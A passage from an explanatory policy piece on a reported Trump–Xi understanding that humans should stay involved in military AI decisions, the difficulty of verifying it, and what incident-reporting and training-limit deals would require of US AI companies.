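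Trump and Xi did agree on one limit. Bessent said afterwards that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this separate from the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the summit, the US government had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither country has explained how the military understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's targets without reading them would still count as human involvement.

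Washington has not needed to own an AI company for the measures so far. They concern what governments do themselves or tell each other, so they require little from the labs. The warning channel will require more, because American officials can only warn Beijing about an incident if they know about it. That is a reason to make companies report serious incidents promptly. To enforce a deal limiting training, the government would need the power to stop a company that refused to comply, and Congress has not yet passed a law that clearly grants it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.
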